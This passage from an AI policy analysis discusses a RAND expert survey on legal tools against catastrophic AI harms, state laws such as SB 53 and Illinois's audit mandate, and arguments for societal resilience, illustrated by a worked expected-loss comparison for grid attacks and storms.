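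For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, the RAND researchers Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US experts in AI technology and policy to rate 11 types of legal tool for desirability and feasibility. They surveyed the panel in several rounds, using the Delphi method. The experts weren't very optimistic about any of the tools, and by the third round they had become more skeptical that most were feasible.

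The panel rated incentives to find and disclose risks, along with voluntary safety standards, as the most promising approaches. It rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may develop or use AI as the least promising. It also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues suggest starting with steps that don't need federal action, such as disclosure programs and legal protection for researchers who look for dangerous flaws.

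SB 53 is close to what the panel preferred, since it emphasizes disclosure and lets companies choose their own standards. But the survey took place in January and February 2025, before the cyber tests and attacks of 2026. Illinois made audits mandatory about 17 months later, so they were more feasible than the panel expected, at least in one state. No audit under that law has taken place, so it is still unclear whether they are desirable. The survey had only 24 participants, so its results are better as a guide to the problems each measure might face than as a ranking.

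### Preparing for attacks that get through

Laws about frontier models try to prevent disasters at their source. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. If they are right, hospitals, utilities and public health agencies may have time to prepare, but they will need funding to do so.

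The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* describes risk in terms of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Rules for developers mainly reduce the threat. Repairing software flaws reduces vulnerability, and backup power, spare equipment and crisis teams reduce the consequences. The Federation recommends all three kinds of measures because even well-governed systems will fail. It also recommends tracking a few warning signs, such as how long AI systems can work on their own, and linking them to policy decisions, which would give officials a reason to act before a disaster made the news.

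Resilience measures can reduce the damage from many kinds of disaster. Suppose an AI-enabled attack on a power grid has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and a storm has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $20 billion. A rule that halved the chance of the attack would save an expected $50 million a year. Spare transformers and backup power that cut the damage from either event by 20% would save an expected $60 million a year, $20 million from attacks and $40 million from storms. The equipment would save more in total, even though the rule would do more to reduce AI harm. The equipment would also help if the attacker used a foreign or stolen model that no state law could control.

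Nobody has compared spending on resilience with spending on other defenses against AI, so it is hard to verify whether resilience is the most neglected. The claim fits the federal government's record of spending far more on disaster relief than on preparedness. Much resilience work is also dull and local, and unlikely to appear in a document about AI. For example, a state could greatly improve its defenses against an AI-enabled epidemic by hiring more public health staff, but this would not change a count of its AI policies.

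Resilience can't replace rules for developers, though. Backup power limits the damage from a blackout, but hospitals can't bring back people who die in the first weeks of an epidemic, and a society can't recover from extinction. Utilities and hospitals also need to know which threats to prepare for. A developer is often the first to learn that a new model can break into a certain kind of control system. If the law requires the developer to share that information before anyone uses the model in an attack, a utility can start repairs sooner.
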